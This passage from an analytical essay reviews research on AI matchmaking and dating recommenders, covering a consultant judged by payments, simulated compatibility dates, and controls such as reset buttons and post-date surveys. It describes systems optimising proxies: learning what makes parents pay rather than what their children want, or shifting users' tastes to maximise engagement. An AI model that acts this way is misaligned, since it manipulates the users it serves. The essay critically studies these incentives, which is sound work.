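How the company judges its matchmaker also matters. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) studies an AI consultant that a major Chinese matchmaking platform deployed in 2025. Parents register on behalf of their adult children and talk to the consultant about possible partners. The premium service costs 469 yuan a month or 1,688 yuan a year. The study's pilot counted a conversation as a success if the parent discussed the price with a serious intention to buy, and its larger phase counted actual payments. A consultant trained on this outcome would learn what makes parents pay, but it wouldn't need to learn anything about what their children want.

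*Love First, Know Later* (2025) proposes using language models to simulate conversations between two users before they meet. Another model rates each conversation from both people's points of view and from an outsider's, and the system combines the ratings into a compatibility score. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the suggested matches approach the best stable matching as the simulated users become more accurate. But the system uses people's past matching decisions to learn how to weight the ratings. If earlier suggestions influenced those decisions, that influence carries over into the score, however realistic the simulated conversations are.

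### Controls, resets and questions after the date

Users who have stated an aim still need a way to make the app follow it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who try to steer a system that maximises engagement. In the model, each user has a reflective side that decides whether to open an item and an impulsive side that decides how long to stay.

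Suppose Leila spends ten minutes on each charming man's profile she opens and four on each reliable man's, and she opens every reliable one. An app that maximises the time she spends on it will rank reliable men higher only if she opens fewer than 40% of the charming profiles, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. Each time she skips one, she gives up something she would have enjoyed, so skipping them is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali proves that users with too little foresight end up serving the algorithm's objective instead of their own.

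A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead users need to think. This supports giving them a free and visible "fewer like this" button, so that they don't have to steer recommendations through their likes. The result is theoretical, and the model assumes that users' interests stay fixed during a session.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who ignore some recommendations to stop their preferences from drifting. It draws on the idea that people return to their original opinions once the influence weakens. If this holds for attraction, a pause button would let users return to their original preferences on their own. But an app that has narrowed a user's suggestions could narrow them again when the user comes back.

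A reset button would deal with that by deleting what the system has inferred. It should help most when the recommender has changed and the user hasn't, as seems to have happened on the video platform. It would help Omar less once his tastes have changed, because he would still like Bs and the app would soon relearn this. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about retraining, which can't undo lock-in if people now ask for what the system led them to want.

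An operator could also learn from resetting recommendations for a random group of users. If many of them soon got a different type of suggestion, chance in their early suggestions had probably determined much of what they saw before the reset. If they returned to the same type, the operator still couldn't tell whether they had joined with that taste or acquired it on the app. Some users would lose good suggestions, so they should be able to restore their old settings.

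To learn whether people are glad they met, which none of these controls measures, an operator has to ask them after their dates. It should ask both people, ask again some weeks later, and include those who have left the app. Liangpei plans to ask pairs who have chatted for more than a week whether they want to meet, which would be a natural starting point for follow-up.

Users' ratings after a date reflect their later preferences, so a system that maximised those ratings would have the same incentives as one trained on final reward. Asking whether the date served the aim the user stated on joining would weaken these incentives, though users may remember their aims differently or have good reason to change them. Praising the algorithm to users could also raise their ratings. In Sharabi's survey, people with more faith in the matching process reported better dates. An operator that uses these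 ratings to compare two rankings should therefore tell both groups of users the same thing about how it chose their matches.
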